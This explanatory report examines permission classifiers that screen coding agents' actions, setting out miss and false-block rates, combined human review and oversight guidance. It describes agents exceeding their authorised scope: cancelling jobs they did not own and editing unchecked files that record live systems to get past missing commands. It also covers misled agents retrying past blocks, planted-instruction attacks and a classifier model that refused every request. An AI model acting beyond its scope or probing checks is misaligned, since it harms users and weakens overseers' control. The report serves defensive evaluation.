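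For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Companies can add their own entries in plain language. A developer's exception can override a company's soft denial, so companies should not rely on soft denials to enforce firm limits.

Even a hard denial is text that a model has to interpret, so for actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in settings that the company controls. A limit that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker still. The classifier applies it, but Anthropic warns that it can be lost when the software compresses a long session. Summer Yue thought her instruction to OpenClaw had been lost this way.

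When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code refuses the call.

The limit on repeated blocks matters because every attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 30% after three attempts and 90% after 20. Real attempts at the same goal resemble one another, so these figures are probably too high, but the risk still grows with each attempt.

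When Claude Code runs unattended, no one is there to take over. The software was originally designed to end the run when it reached the limit on refusals. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A few mistaken refusals therefore don't end an overnight run, but a misled agent can keep trying. A company that runs agents overnight could restore the earlier behaviour by using its own software to count refusals and stop the agent.

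### Why the measured miss rates range from 7% to 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* reports the most critical outside test of auto mode, in which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance requests in April 2026. One was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. A language model checked each of the agent's 253 changes against the researchers' list of the jobs, files, services and code branches the agent was allowed to touch.

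Their results look very different from Anthropic's:

| Harmful actions in the test | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task, March 2026 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,053 displays of a clearly dangerous command, August 2026 | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| 142 changes outside the scope of ambiguous requests, April 2026 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
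| The 91 of those changes that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% does not contradict the 17%, because the two tests covered different work. Their requests placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas many of the commands in the other tests would be dangerous in almost any setting. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they may under-represent mistakes that are hard to notice. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

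Part of the 81% comes from calls that the classifier never examined. Of the 253 changes, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without checking. Anthropic allows them because programmers can inspect and undo such edits with version control. In this test, however, some project files recorded the state of live systems. When the usual command was missing, the agent edited those files directly, and all 51 unauthorised edits went through. A company can avoid this by keeping operational records out of folders that the agent may edit freely.

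The requests also left out the rules the researchers used to judge the actions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests in November on newer versions of three products. The automated reviewers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose files it could delete.

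The researchers then added a sentence stating the permitted scope, such as only files in the "dev" area that belong to Alex and to the "auth" component. They had the products judge the same actions again:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | Harmless actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
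| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's starting figure is 67% here and 54% in the first run because the classifier's answers vary. The classifier made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes on the same 24 actions on three occasions, so a difference of a few points between two tests this small means little.

Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions than before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests that reached Claude Code's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tasks, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions with the stronger model, up from 23.

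Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the sentences came from the researchers' answer key, so they were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues did not test the partial or mistaken instructions that ordinary users might write.

Some errors remained even with the scope stated. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, which does not reveal who owns it. A set of test models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they could not see the results of the agent's earlier searches, and 4% when they could. Hiding tool results from the classifier protects it from planted text but can also hide facts it needs, such as who owns a job. A policy engine could avoid this tradeoff by looking up the owner itself and passing the classifier only that fact.

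Codex showed a different weakness. It rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it gave 30 medium-risk actions a low rating for authorisation but still approved 16 of them, mostly because it considered the possible damage small or reversible. To keep its agent within a scope, the retailer should put the limit in a deny rule wherever software can test it. For example, software can test "Refund only orders that belong to this customer" because the order record identifies the customer.

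The rate of mistaken blocks determines how much work staff have to do. Suppose an automated reviewer checks the retailer's 10,000 calls, nearly all of them harmless, and staff look at every block. If the rate is 0.4%, staff would review about 40 mistaken blocks, which would take 20 minutes. At 31.9%, they would review about 3,190, which would take nearly 27 hours. The retailer should therefore measure the rate on its own calls before relying on either figure.

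### The case for keeping people in the decision

Wang and colleagues argue that a model cannot replace human judgment about what an agent may do. A request such as "fix this bug" is too vague to settle whether each later action is acceptable. Only the user knows some of the missing facts, so even a perfect model could not supply them. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. When people write a rule or approve an action, they express their intent directly, so nobody has to infer it. As practical evidence, Wang and colleagues note that none of the products they had examined relied on a model to check actions against the user's request.

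The point about practice quickly became outdated, since Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code now all offer automated review. The argument about missing facts still largely holds. Yang and colleagues found that most of the errors came from rules nobody had stated, and that these errors persisted with stronger models.

In those results, a person's instruction before the task began helped, but that does not support asking a person about every call. Wang and colleagues would also count that instruction as human participation. They describe the current approval prompts as broken and compare them to early browser warnings, which most people ignored until designers simplified them and showed them less often. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to use people's attention, and the evidence favours using it to set the scope.

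The risk that an attacker misleads the checker is harder to assess. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds.

Evidence from real use is also limited. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

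When a company uses both kinds of reviewer, how it combines them matters. If each command the classifier blocked in the experiment had gone to the tester for a final decision, and the testers had answered as they did, the two together would have stopped only 137 of the dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A warning from the classifier might have made the testers more careful, but nobody tested that. Letting either reviewer refuse a command would have worked better, but the testers would have added only six refusals to the classifier's.

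Catching those six would be expensive. With the earlier illustrative figures, a 40-cent human check on every call that the classifier allows would pay only if a harmful call cost about $70,000 or more. Few refunds come close to that, but deleting a production database might. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it warned in its earlier post that auto mode does not replace careful human review there. The review has to be careful because a person who approves the prompt without reading it adds almost no protection.

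### What official texts ask of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How much oversight the law requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

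The article does not generally require a person to approve every action, so a tiered system could satisfy it. But being able to stop an agent is of little use when a call does immediate harm, as at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. Effective oversight of such calls has to happen before they run.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that only pays refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

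Singapore has published more specific advice for agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is guidance for organisations, not a law. It accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale and recommends requiring approval at chosen points:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
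- irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- actions for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a set amount.

Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require reviewers to give a written reason before they approve or reject. This makes it harder to approve by reflex but adds work to each review, so it suits only a small number of calls. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if reviewers are unreachable or no approval policy covers it.

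One of the framework's case studies shows how hard it is to apply such advice consistently. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, requires its coding agent to get approval before editing files or running shell commands. Approval to edit files expires when the session ends. Approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project, even though a shell can do far more damage. Tencent partly makes up for this by monitoring commands and asking for approval again when one looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved that kind of command.

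IMDA also asks organisations to check whether their reviewers are still paying attention. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or very short response times may mean reviewers are approving actions without reading them.

Neither measure is conclusive, since most of the calls may be safe. A target for rejections could also encourage staff to refuse legitimate refunds. The false requests described earlier are a better test. The retailer can put the resulting catch rate into the review-cost formula and stop asking staff to review calls when a review costs more than it saves.
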